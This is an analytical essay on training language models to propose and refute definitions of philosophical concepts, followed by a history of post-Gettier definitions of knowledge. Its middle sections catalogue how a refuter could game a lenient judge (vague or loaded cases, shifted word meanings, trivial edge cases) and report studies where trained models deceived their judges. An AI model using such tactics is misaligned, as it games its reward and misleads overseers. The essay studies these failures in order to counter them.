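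Part of the skill of finding inputs that break faulty programs would probably carry over to attacking definitions. Both require a model to work out exactly how something handles a case, whether it is a program processing an input or a definition classifying an example. Practice with programs should produce fewer attacks like the one about the closed shop, where the definition was right. But the correct output for a program is fixed in advance, so this practice doesn't train a model to judge whether make-believe without rules is a game.

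*Can Language Models Falsify?* leaves counterexamples to claims in ordinary language for future work, but a researcher could test this directly by training a refuter on the paper's faulty programs. The model would attack a set of definitions before and after training, and philosophers would rate the attacks without knowing which version produced them. The researcher would need about 360 attacks from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share accepted from 32%, the figure for Opus, to 42%. The raters should also record why they reject a case. If the only improvement is that fewer attacks misread the definition, the model has learned to apply definitions more carefully, but its verdicts on cases are no better than before.

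## How a reward for counterexamples can be gamed

A model games a reward when it scores well by exploiting the check instead of doing the task. AlphaEvolve exploited faulty scoring programs in mathematics, and a judge that accepts 47% of bad counterexamples is much easier to exploit. This can happen without either player intending to cheat, because the training algorithm makes any rewarded behavior more likely, even when the reward was a mistake.

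### Bad attacks that a judge may accept

A refuter can game the reward most easily by leaving the case vague. Suppose lying is defined as asserting something you don't believe, and the refuter offers "a politician who answers evasively about her taxes". A judge who imagines her misleading people with true statements may decide that she is lying and accept the case. Cooper and colleagues had this problem when they rated philosophical critiques. Some critiques by language models pointed vaguely towards an obvious good objection, and the raters disagreed about how much credit to give. To detect a vague case, a developer can ask several judges what happens in it and check whether their accounts agree.

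A refuter can also include the verdict in the description of the case, as in "Ana lies to her landlord by telling him that she posted a cheque yesterday. She did post one, but to her dentist." Ana believes what she says, so the definition implies that she isn't lying. Many people would say that she misled her landlord without lying, but the refuter has already called it a lie. If replacing "lies to her landlord by telling him" with "tells her landlord" changes the judge's verdict, the original verdict came from the wording.

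Shifting the meaning of a word is harder to spot. In the experiment by Drucker and Mahowald, one definition required neighbours to live in close proximity, and Opus offered the counterexample of a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away. The human raters and Opus, as judge, all rejected this because two miles can be close in the country. A less careful judge might accept it by using a town's standard of closeness to apply the definition and a rural standard to decide whether the families are neighbours. Writing "close by local standards" into the definition removes the apparent conflict.

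Finally, a refuter can collect rewards for trivial edge cases. Opus used a bread bowl, a hollowed-out loaf used as a dish, as a counterexample to a definition of a sandwich. Even if that counterexample succeeds, a refuter could go on to rolls, pies and stuffed pancakes and collect a reward each time. The signs of this are low importance scores and a string of accepted cases that differ only in their details.

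### Definitions that are hard to hit

A circular definition is the proposer's safest choice. "To lie is to speak mendaciously" has no counterexamples, because "mendaciously" means in a lying way. A developer can detect circularity by asking the judge to explain each condition without using "lie" or a synonym.

A vague definition is almost as safe from counterexamples. If a game is "an activity that people take up in a suitably playful spirit", the proposer can reply that the stressed poker player's spirit is suitably playful and an accountant's isn't. Judges who independently apply such a definition to new cases will often disagree about what it implies.

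The proposer can also answer each attack with an exception, such as "unless you are an actor". A developer can recognise this because each new clause fixes one known case and does nothing for cases the proposer hasn't seen.

The proposer can also narrow the target: "In a criminal trial, to lie is to testify to something you believe is false." The boy with chocolate on his face is then no longer a counterexample, because he isn't on trial. If the developer keeps the old counterexamples, many of them will become irrelevant at once after such a repair. Drucker and Mahowald's instructions ruled out these repairs, but an instruction has little effect in training unless the judge enforces it.

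### Five tries at a lenient judge

A refuter doesn't need any special trick if it can keep trying. Suppose it writes five bad counterexamples to a correct definition, and the judge accepts each with probability 0.47, independently of the others. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.53⁵ ≈ 0.96.

So the judge would wrongly count about 96% of correct definitions as refuted. Even a judge that accepted only 5% of bad cases would make this mistake with 23% of correct definitions, and to keep the figure below 5% it could accept only about one bad case in a hundred. The error rate would be lower if the refuter submitted five versions of the same case, because the judge would probably treat them alike.

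More attempts also help find genuine counterexamples, but they don't make an accepted one more trustworthy. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied models that write programs until one passes a set of tests. If some faulty programs can pass the tests, further attempts can't reduce the chance that a passing program is faulty. When the researchers included a penalty for faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computing. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that solutions wrongly counted as correct were more common on harder benchmarks.

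Definitions that have already been repaired several times are hard tasks in this sense. If half of all attacks are good, and the judge accepts 88% of good ones and 47% of bad ones, about 65% of the accepted attacks are good. If only a tenth of all attacks are good, that share falls to about 17%.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

A better judge would help, and one way to build it is to train it on expert ratings. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset of 951 critiques on the premise that arguments are easier to assess than conclusions. For example, we may not know whether utilitarianism is true, but we can tell that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare is nearly irrelevant to someone who has discussed only finite cases. Cooper and colleagues also point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often agree on which arguments are important.

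Emery Cooper rated 946 of the critiques by hand, and five other people added 512 ratings. Rating a short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on centrality (how much the criticised text depends on the claims under attack), strength (how far the critique refutes those claims), correctness, clarity, dead weight and focus on a single issue. For a seventh, overall score, they started with strength multiplied by centrality and adjusted for other virtues and faults.

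Of the tricks above, a vague attack should lose marks for clarity and a trivial one for centrality, while appeals to authority add nothing to strength. But strength times centrality would be a poor reward by itself, because a critique with one good argument and nine bad ones generally gets the same product as the good argument alone. A model trained on that product would learn to include every objection it could generate. The scores for correctness and focus are meant to penalize this.

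The premise holds up fairly well. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was right came to agree closely on the critique's strength. But one of the few large disagreements that remained after hours of discussion was about a thought experiment. The text under criticism claimed that only other people's interference can make someone unfree. The critique compared a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs at birth, and argued that it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The comparison is in effect a counterexample to a definition of freedom, and the raters had to decide how convincing its verdict was to score the critique. Rating arguments therefore helps least with judging the verdict, which is the hardest part of the check to automate.

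The dataset has since grown to 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). A model's score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average rating, as Epoch AI explains. Because human ratings are noisy, the best achievable score is probably about 85, and in August 2026 the best models were still well below that.

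### A judge trained on the ratings

The 2026 post *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to teach this skill to Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model. The researchers trained it to predict the expert's rating of each critique as a digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first. They then tested it on critiques it hadn't seen.

The original model was bad at recognising worthless critiques. In one test set, the expert had given 100 critiques an overall score of 0.1 or less. The original model gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of the 58 that models had written and to 10% of the 42 that people had written. The trained judge gave none of the 100 a score that high. Training also closed about half the gap in ranking error between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge.

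The difference between 29% and 10% suggests that the original model was swayed by fluent, confident prose. Part of the difference may instead be because the dataset's creators deliberately included model-written critiques that had misled other judges. The trained judge might also have learned a shortcut. Most of the model-written critiques were weak and nearly all the researchers' long critiques were strong, so a judge could do well just by recognising who wrote each one. To test for this, the researchers had the critiques rewritten. The trained judge kept its advantage over the original model, so it wasn't simply relying on wording, but it may still have relied on shallow clues that survive a paraphrase.

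This is good evidence that a few hundred expert ratings can improve a judge, but it doesn't show that the judge would hold up when a model is trained against it. If a judge accepts none of 58 bad critiques, its true error rate could still be about 5%, and at that rate at least one of five bad attempts would pass 23% of the time. Nobody had yet trained a model to fool this judge. The researchers call that the natural next step, and they expect reward hacking (gaming the reward) to be a major challenge.

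### What happens when a model trains against a judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score J as

J = r + B + ε,

where r is the true quality of the answer, B is the judge's bias (towards long answers, for example) and ε is random noise. Training goes wrong when it raises B instead of r. Asking the judge eight times and averaging the votes reduces ε but leaves B as it was.

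*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this in medicine and science, where a judge gave a model credit for each item on a checklist. The study compared the judge with a panel of three stronger models from different companies, which played no part in the reward. Before training, only about 10% of the weaker judge's decisions in medicine gave credit that most of the panel would have denied. Of the items for which the model newly gained credit, the whole panel rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. A judge's error rate before training can therefore greatly understate its errors during training.

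The weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, gave credit for things an answer only implied, and treated a related concept as the one required. A refuter that offers vague cases or shifts the meaning of a word would rely on the last two of these mistakes.

A judge that does well on a fixed test can still fail when a model is trained against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate a larger model. Some judges reasoned before giving a score and others didn't, but both kinds agreed with the larger model about equally well. Models trained against the judges that didn't reason soon scored higher with those judges and lower with the larger model. Models trained against the reasoning judges scored well with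 both those judges and the larger model, but they did so by learning to write answers that deceived them, and these answers also deceived GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark.

It may be possible to predict which weakness a model will exploit first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often a model produced each type of bad answer before training by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the type with the highest product. Suppose 20% of a refuter's attacks are vague and the judge accepts 60% of those, while 2% are loaded and the judge accepts 90% of those. The products are 0.12 and 0.018, so the developer should deal with vague attacks first, even though the judge accepts a larger share of the loaded ones.

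The researchers had taught small models to produce the bad answers, because the models almost never did so naturally. The method doesn't predict which weaknesses will come later. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. When honest attempts usually fail, an accepted bad answer may be the only success in its group, so the algorithm reinforces it strongly. A refuter facing a definition that has been repaired many times would be in the same position.

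### Plausible to whom?

Even if a judge perfectly predicted what philosophers find convincing, training a model to satisfy it wouldn't guarantee true conclusions. People who are confused about philosophy can come to find incompatible views highly plausible, depending on where they start, as the differences between the analytic, continental and non-Western traditions suggest. Training a model to sound plausible would also make it harder to tell whether its philosophy was any good, because we normally detect bad philosophy by noticing that it sounds wrong.

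One answer is to train for something other than plausibility and use plausibility only to catch errors, but it is hard to say what the other target would be. Consistency checks test only one aspect of plausibility, and a philosopher working alone also selects for plausibility when she keeps the ideas that seem good to her. In an exchange published by Forethought, one participant suggests training on cases where we are already confident of the right answer. The other replies that there is more to epistemology than extrapolating from labelled examples, and that we can also ask whether the norms a model follows are plausible in themselves.

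Developers probably can't avoid relying on somebody's judgment, but they can keep some judgments out of the reward. If philosophers judge a separate set of attacks and their verdicts never affect training, the refuter isn't rewarded for winning those philosophers' approval in particular, so their verdicts remain a useful test.

### How well the remedies work

A penalty for rejected attacks discourages careless ones, but it won't stop a refuter that has found a reliable trick. If the judge accepts a type of bad attack with probability *b* and the penalty for a rejection is L, each such attack earns on average

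b − L(1 − b),

which is positive whenever b is above L/(1 + L). A penalty of 2 therefore deters only tricks that work less than two thirds of the time. The penalty also has to apply to every attempt. If the refuter can submit five attacks and only the best one counts, four rejections cost it nothing.

A length penalty discourages lists of exceptions and padded attacks, but it can also favour circular and vague definitions, because these can be very short. "To lie is to speak mendaciously" is circular and has only six words. A developer who penalizes length should therefore also test whether separate judges can apply the definition and get the same results.

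A second check can catch a refuter that misreports what a definition implies. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade mathematical proofs and saw that it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing the flaws. They added a second model to check that each alleged flaw existed and justified the grade. The second model's average quality score for the grader's reports then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. These scores had been part of the grader's reward, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. A second check would still suit counterexamples, because checking how a definition classifies a case is easier than deciding whether the concept applies.

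*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring answers on a random selection of criteria at each step, so that no fixed template reliably earns a high score. A developer could vary the extra tests in the same way, rewording the case neutrally in one round and asking judges to retell it in another. The developer would still have to check in every round whether the case is a genuine counterexample.

Fresh judges, meaning models that took no part in training, can help detect problems. If they reject answers that the training judge accepts, something has probably gone wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel revealed a problem this way that the training judge's scores had hidden. When fresh judges agree with the training judge, that is weaker evidence that the answers are good, because the answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment fooled judges that the models had never trained against.

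Human audits are the best remedy, but they are slow. If one trick accounts for 5% of the accepted attacks, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. At 5 to 15 minutes each, rating the sample takes 5 to 15 hours, and the auditors still have to recognise the trick. Checking their work helps. In Cooper and colleagues' group exercise, Emery Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123 on a combined measure of the scores, and her double-checked ratings differed by 0.077. It is sensible for the developer to retrain the judge on the audited cases, but the next audit then needs new ones.

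Scoring counterexamples by importance reduces the reward for collecting edge cases like the bread bowl. But a judge may mistake a deep counterexample for a trivial one. The case of a man who happens to have ten coins in his pocket could easily look like an oddity that needs only a small exception, and a refuter that received little reward for such cases would learn to stop looking for them.

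## What a definition's survival shows and what refutation leaves out

Suppose a developer has prevented gaming, so that the refuter offers only honest counterexamples and the judge makes no mistakes. A definition that survives every attack may then be correct, or it may have a flaw the refuter missed. After 1963, epistemologists repeatedly wrote new definitions of knowledge to handle the known cases, and then somebody thought of another case.

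### Repairs after Gettier

Michael Clark proposed a repair within six months of Gettier's paper. Goldman (1967) reports in *A Causal Theory of Knowing* that Clark required all of a person's grounds for a belief to be true, along with the grounds for those grounds. This requirement handles Gettier's Smith cases, but the case of the usher who miscounts the hall shows that it is too narrow.

Clark's definition also seems too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes James, who sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes there is a dog there. He is looking at a robot that nobody could tell from a dog by sight, but a real dog is hidden a few feet away. His belief is justified and true, yet he doesn't know there is a dog there. He apparently didn't infer the belief at all, so he didn't infer it from anything false. A defender of Clark could reply that James relied on the false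 belief that the thing in front of him was a dog, so whether the case refutes the definition depends on how much of seeing is inference.

Goldman proposed that knowledge requires a causal connection between the fact and the belief. Smith's belief about the Ford and Barcelona is true because Brown is in Barcelona, but Brown's being there played no part in causing the belief. If Smith had read a letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark, he might have known. Goldman also imagines someone who finds old lava and correctly concludes that a nearby mountain erupted centuries ago. She knows this if the lava came from the eruption. But suppose one man removed all that lava, and a century later another man, who had never heard of the eruption, scattered fresh lava to make it look as if there had been one. Then she doesn't know, even though she has the same evidence and the same true belief.

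Goldman looked for counterexamples to his own definition and found a case in which two mistakes cancel out. A reporter files a true story, the newspaper prints it with a stray "not", and a reader overlooks the "not". The fact caused the reader's belief, but the belief isn't knowledge. Goldman therefore added the requirement that a person who infers something must be right about the important links in the causal chain.

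The causal theory is right about James, since the hidden dog did nothing to cause his belief. But Goldman gave up the causal requirement in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976) because of the barn façade case, which the encyclopedia credits to Carl Ginet. Henry looks at the only real barn in a district full of façades. The barn causes his belief in the ordinary way, but Goldman thought we would deny that he knows. The case is weaker evidence against the causal theory than it seemed in 1976, because half the people Hall and colleagues surveyed said that Gerald, who is in Henry's position, does know. Specialists in epistemology have tended to say the same, and Ernest Sosa accepts that verdict.

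In 1981, Robert Nozick defended a condition called sensitivity, which requires that the person would not believe the proposition if it were false. Dharmottara's travellers fail this test, because the mirage would have convinced them even if there had been no water under the rock. Saul Kripke objected with a new version of the barn case, in which every real barn is red and every façade is green, though Henry doesn't know that colour matters. Henry's belief that he is looking at a red barn is sensitive, because he wouldn't hold it if it were false, but his belief that he is looking at a barn is not, because a green façade would have fooled him. Under Nozick's condition, Henry can therefore know that he sees a red barn but cannot know that he sees a barn.

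Keith DeRose found a similar pair of claims. George can see and use his hands, so on Nozick's condition he can know that he has them. But if he were the handless victim of a deceiving demon, he would still believe that he wasn't such a victim, so he can't know that he isn't one. Kripke's and DeRose's objections are stronger than the original barn case because they don't depend on a firm verdict about whether Henry or George knows. Whatever we think of each claim alone, it is hard to accept both claims in either pair.

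In 1999 Sosa suggested replacing sensitivity with safety, which requires that the belief be true in all nearby possible situations in which the person holds it. George meets this condition if no demon is close to deceiving him. Juan Comesaña replied with a story about a Halloween party. Judy gives every guest the correct directions, but the party will move if she sees Michael, whom the host wants to avoid. One guest very nearly comes dressed as Michael, but doesn't. He seems to know where the party is, although his belief could easily have been false.

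A defender of safety can answer that the situation with the costume isn't "nearby" in the relevant sense. Unless she has said what counts as nearby, she could give that answer to any counterexample. Williamson thinks that we may sometimes have to decide whether a person knows before we can tell whether the belief is safe. This doesn't trouble him, because he doesn't use safety to define knowledge. It would be fatal to a definition, because a condition can never conflict with our verdict about whether someone knows if we use that verdict to decide whether the condition is met.

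### A recipe for Gettier cases

Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, argued that many of these repairs were bound to fail. Her target is any definition on which knowledge is true belief plus something else, where the something else is closely tied to truth but doesn't guarantee it. You can refute such a definition as follows:

1. Find a false belief that meets all the other conditions well enough for knowledge. One must be possible, because those conditions don't guarantee truth.
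2. Make sure that the belief is false through bad luck. If some regular feature of the situation made it false, the definition's author could add a condition to exclude that feature.
3. Add a piece of good luck that makes the belief true and leaves everything else as it was.

Zagzebski tried this on Alvin Plantinga's theory, which requires that a person's faculties be working properly in a suitable environment. Mary looks across a dim living room at a man in her husband's usual chair and takes him to be her husband, whom she has often seen there. The man is her husband's brother, who she has good reason to think is in Australia. Her belief that her husband is in the living room is false, but it meets Plantinga's conditions because her eyes are working as well as they usually do. If her husband is also in the room, on the other side where she can't see him, her belief is true, but she still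 doesn't know that he is there.

Other philosophers had required that no further evidence would undermine the person's justification. If "further evidence" covers every truth, this condition guarantees that the belief is true, because some truth will always count against a false belief. The recipe still produces counterexamples to a weaker version. For example, Dr Jones concludes that her patient has virus X, because he has all the symptoms and very high antibody levels. In fact an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies remain from an old infection. Suppose he also caught virus X again so recently that it hasn't affected his symptoms or antibody levels. Jones's belief is then true, well supported and not based on any false belief, but she is right only by luck.

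Some philosophers respond by making justification guarantee truth, which blocks the recipe at its first step. Zagzebski notes that few have taken this view, although Dutant thinks it is closer to what earlier philosophers held. Oddly, it implies that Mary would be justified on the evenings when her husband is in the chair but not on the evening when his brother is, even if she did the same thing each time.

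One could also accept that people in Gettier cases have knowledge. Zagzebski thinks this might suit someone who believes that even our best methods usually lead to false theories, so that any knowledge we have is largely luck, but it would not suit many others.

The remaining replies require the right kind of connection between the belief and the truth. Under Peter Unger's 1968 definition, the person must not be right by accident. But if you win an encyclopedia in a raffle and learn from it, you are lucky to have those true beliefs, and you still know what you read. Unger has to say which accidents matter without mentioning knowledge, and Goldman complained in 1976 that the notion of an accident needed explaining.

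In an example from Sosa's later theory, a gust of wind blows an archer's skilful shot off course, and another gust blows it back to the target. The shot hits, but not *because* it was skilful. Sosa defines knowledge as belief that is true because of the believer's skill, which excludes Mary. The causal theory avoids the recipe for a similar reason. It requires the fact to cause the belief, so no false belief can meet its condition, and the recipe has to start from one that does. Avoiding the recipe doesn't make either theory correct, but Zagzebski's argument does show where a new proposal has to differ from the old ones.

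A refuter that had learned the recipe could refute thousands of definitions of the vulnerable kind. It would get the same reward for the thousandth refutation as for the first, and none for recognizing, as Zagzebski did, that the definitions all have the same fault.

### How much ten survived attacks prove

Popper judged how well a theory was corroborated by the severity of the tests it had survived, not by their number. A test is severe if a false theory would probably fail it, so the justified-true-belief account's success with plain cases counted for little. According to *Karl Popper on the Web*, he also wanted the replacement for a refuted theory to be more testable than the original, and he called a change that makes a theory less testable an "immunizing stratagem". Answering Comesaña with an unexplained sense of "nearby" would be an example of such a change.

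Popper denied that corroboration makes a theory more probable. If we set that aside, a calculation shows how much severity matters. Suppose that a new definition has a 5% chance of being right, that each attack on a wrong definition finds a flaw 20% of the time, and that the attacks are independent. A correct definition always survives. A wrong one survives *n* attacks with probability 0.8ⁿ, so by Bayes' theorem the chance that a surviving definition is right is

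0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8ⁿ).

A flawed definition would survive ten attacks with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, so surviving them raises the chance that the definition is correct from 5% to about 33%. It is still probably wrong. If each attack instead had a 50% chance of finding an existing flaw, surviving four would raise the chance from 5% to about 46%.

The calculation assumes that the refuter could find any flaw if it kept trying. Suppose instead that 30% of wrong definitions have only flaws that this refuter can't see, because it never thinks of cases of the necessary kind. Those definitions survive everything, and the formula becomes

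0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8ⁿ)).

| Attacks survived | Chance of being right if the refuter can see every flaw | Chance of being right if it can't see the flaws in 30% of wrong definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 32.9% | 12.3% |
| 20 | 82.0% | 14.6% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 14.9% |

With the blind spot, no number of attacks raises the chance that the definition is correct above 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3), or about 15%. A developer who didn't know about the blind spot would be almost certain that the definition was correct, even though it was probably wrong.

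The developer could estimate the 20% by planting flaws, but not the 30%, because people can plant only the flaws they can think of. Adding a different kind of attacker helps more than further attacks by the same one. If philosophers could eventually refute half the definitions in the refuter's blind spot, a definition's survival against both the refuter and the philosophers would raise the limit to about 26%.

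A repair also sets the count back to zero, since its author made sure that the new version would pass the old attacks.

### Definitions that no tested case can separate

Two different definitions can survive the same attempted counterexamples. The causal theory and sensitivity both imply that Smith doesn't know the claim about the Ford and Barcelona, that the travellers don't know there is water, and that James doesn't know there is a dog. The causal theory implies this because the fact didn't cause the belief, and sensitivity because the person would have held the belief even if it were false. The theories' verdicts don't differ until someone thinks of the façade case, where the causal theory implies that Henry knows and sensitivity implies that he doesn't.

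The artificial example with twenty yes/no questions shows how many rival definitions there can be. Suppose again that the correct definition of lying requires three particular answers, and that two clear lies share ten of their twenty answers. Any three of those ten make a definition that includes both lies, so 120 definitions fit, and only one is correct. A third lie that shares six of the ten answers still leaves 20 definitions that fit.

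More cases will eventually separate these definitions, but no case can separate definitions that agree about every possible case. In ordinary plane geometry, for example, a triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so no triangle fits only one of these descriptions.

Plato's *Euthyphro* has the classic philosophical example. Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father for killing a man, and he is sure that this is the pious thing to do. He defines the pious as what the gods love. Socrates objects that the gods quarrel, so some might love an act that others hate. Euthyphro then says that the pious is what *all* the gods love. Socrates doesn't look for a pious act that some god dislikes. He asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro says that the gods love them because they are pious,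 and Socrates uses this answer against him:

1. The gods love pious acts because those acts are pious.
2. An act is god-loved because the gods love it.
3. If being pious were the same thing as being god-loved, then by (1) the gods would love pious acts because those acts were god-loved.
4. By (2), the acts would be god-loved because the gods loved them, so the explanation would go round in a circle.

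Socrates concludes that being loved by the gods is something that happens to pious acts, and that Euthyphro hasn't said what piety is. He could be right even if the gods loved all pious acts, and nothing else, in every possible situation.

The argument depends on Euthyphro's answer. Someone who thinks that the gods' love *makes* an act pious will reject (1), and Socrates gives her no reason to change her mind. But she and Euthyphro could agree about which acts are pious, so they would have to settle their disagreement by arguing about what explains what. A judge who only compares definitions with verdicts would score them equally.

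### What a refuter never has to do

Philosophers don't always want a definition that fits existing usage. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap described a procedure that he called explication, in which we replace an inexact concept with a more exact one. He gave four criteria for a good replacement:

- it is similar enough to the old concept to take its place in most uses, though it may differ considerably;
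- it has exact rules of use;
- it is fruitful, meaning that we can use it to state many general laws or theorems;
- it is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Carnap's example was the zoologists' concept of fish, which excludes whales. People once called whales fish, so whales are an obvious counterexample to the concept as a description of that usage. But the zoologists wanted a concept about which they could state more general laws.

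A counterexample shows a lack of similarity, and a case that nobody can classify may show a lack of exactness. Neither shows whether a concept is fruitful. People learn that by using the concept in their theories, sometimes for decades, so fruitfulness is a poor basis for a reward at the end of a training round.

Edward Craig took a similar approach to knowledge in 1990, starting with what people need the concept for. He suggested that they use it to flag reliable informants. His account has intuitive counterexamples, and philosophers disagree about how much they matter. If he is right about what the concept is for, he has explained something that none of the post-1963 repairs to the definition of knowledge tried to explain. But a refuter would get the same reward for attacking his account as for attacking a list of exceptions.

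Sometimes it is unclear whether to look for a definition at all. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked readers to look at games and see whether they have anything in common. Chess has winners and losers, but there are none when a child throws a ball at a wall and catches it. Tennis takes skill, while ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any. He found overlapping similarities, like those of build, eye colour and walk among members of a family, and called them family resemblances.

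Suits, who defined games by their unnecessary obstacles, thought Wittgenstein had not looked hard enough. On Suits's full definition, a player tries to reach a goal that we can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball by hand, and players accept the rules because they make the activity possible. The child at the wall is playing a game if she sets herself a task, such as catching the ball with one hand, and perhaps isn't if she is throwing it idly. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is harder for Suits, because most people would call it a game, although a defender can call it a dance.

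Wittgenstein's examples of games are the kind a good refuter would produce, and they defeat many simple definitions. But we can't tell from them whether to give up or look for a less obvious common feature. No collection of failed definitions would have supplied Suits's idea of an unnecessary obstacle, either.

Williamson responded to the failed definitions of knowledge by giving up on defining it. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he treats knowledge as basic and uses it to explain other things. For example, he holds that a person's evidence consists of exactly what she knows. We can't define every concept in terms of more basic ones, so we can reasonably suppose that some important concepts have no definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that Williamson's view has no very straightforward argument for it, and that the case for it rests mostly on how well the resulting theory works.

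Critics can still bring counterexamples against parts of the theory, such as a detective whose evidence seems to include something false. But to decide whether to explain evidence in terms of knowledge, or knowledge in terms of evidence, we have to compare two large theories by what each explains and what each leaves obscure. A proposer in the training game couldn't follow Williamson, because it has to submit a definition and would get no reward for saying that there isn't one, even if that were true.

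Philosophers also have to choose which questions to ask. In Jason Stanley's *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), Hannah and her wife drive past a crowded bank on a Friday. Hannah says she knows it will be open tomorrow because she was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In a second version, she has the same evidence, but they have a bill to pay and must deposit their money by Saturday. When her wife points out that banks change their hours, Hannah says she doesn't know. Stanley concludes that the more important a question is, the harder it is to know the answer.

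Many philosophers reject Stanley's conclusion, but his question was new, because the repairs after Gettier had assumed that only factors connected with a belief's truth could matter. He raised it with a pair of cases, so skill with cases also helps in raising new questions. But a model that trains on concepts and starting definitions chosen by a developer gets no practice in deciding which questions are worth asking.

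### How a counterexample can lead to a better theory

Refutation can show more than that one definition is false. A good counterexample rules out every definition with the same flaw, and Zagzebski found her recipe by looking at what several counterexamples had in common.

Goldman's second theory is an even better example, because he got it from a case that he took to refute his first. He compared two versions of Henry's drive. We say that Henry knows he is seeing a barn if the district has no façades, but we hesitate if it is full of them. Henry's evidence, his eyesight and the cause of his belief are the same in both versions, so something else must explain the difference. Goldman proposed that to know something, a person must be able to tell the actual situation from any relevant situation in which the belief would be false. The façades make it a relevant possibility that Henry is looking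 at a fake, which he couldn't tell from a real barn.

Goldman could have added "unless there are façades nearby" to his old theory and dealt with Henry just as well. But his new theory also explains a case that this exception would not cover. Sam sees Judy in the street, but she has an identical twin, Trudy, who might well have been there instead. Sam may not know that the woman he sees is Judy, because to know this he has to be able to tell the twins apart.

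The theory was incomplete. Goldman asked whether a façade in Sweden would be relevant to a barn in Henry's district, and left open whether such questions have a correct answer. But the idea was fruitful, and philosophers were still defending versions of it in 2020.

A developer who tested each repair on unfamiliar cases, such as the twins, would favour Goldman's theory over the exception for façades. But someone has to think of the theory first, and Goldman did so by asking why the façades made a difference.
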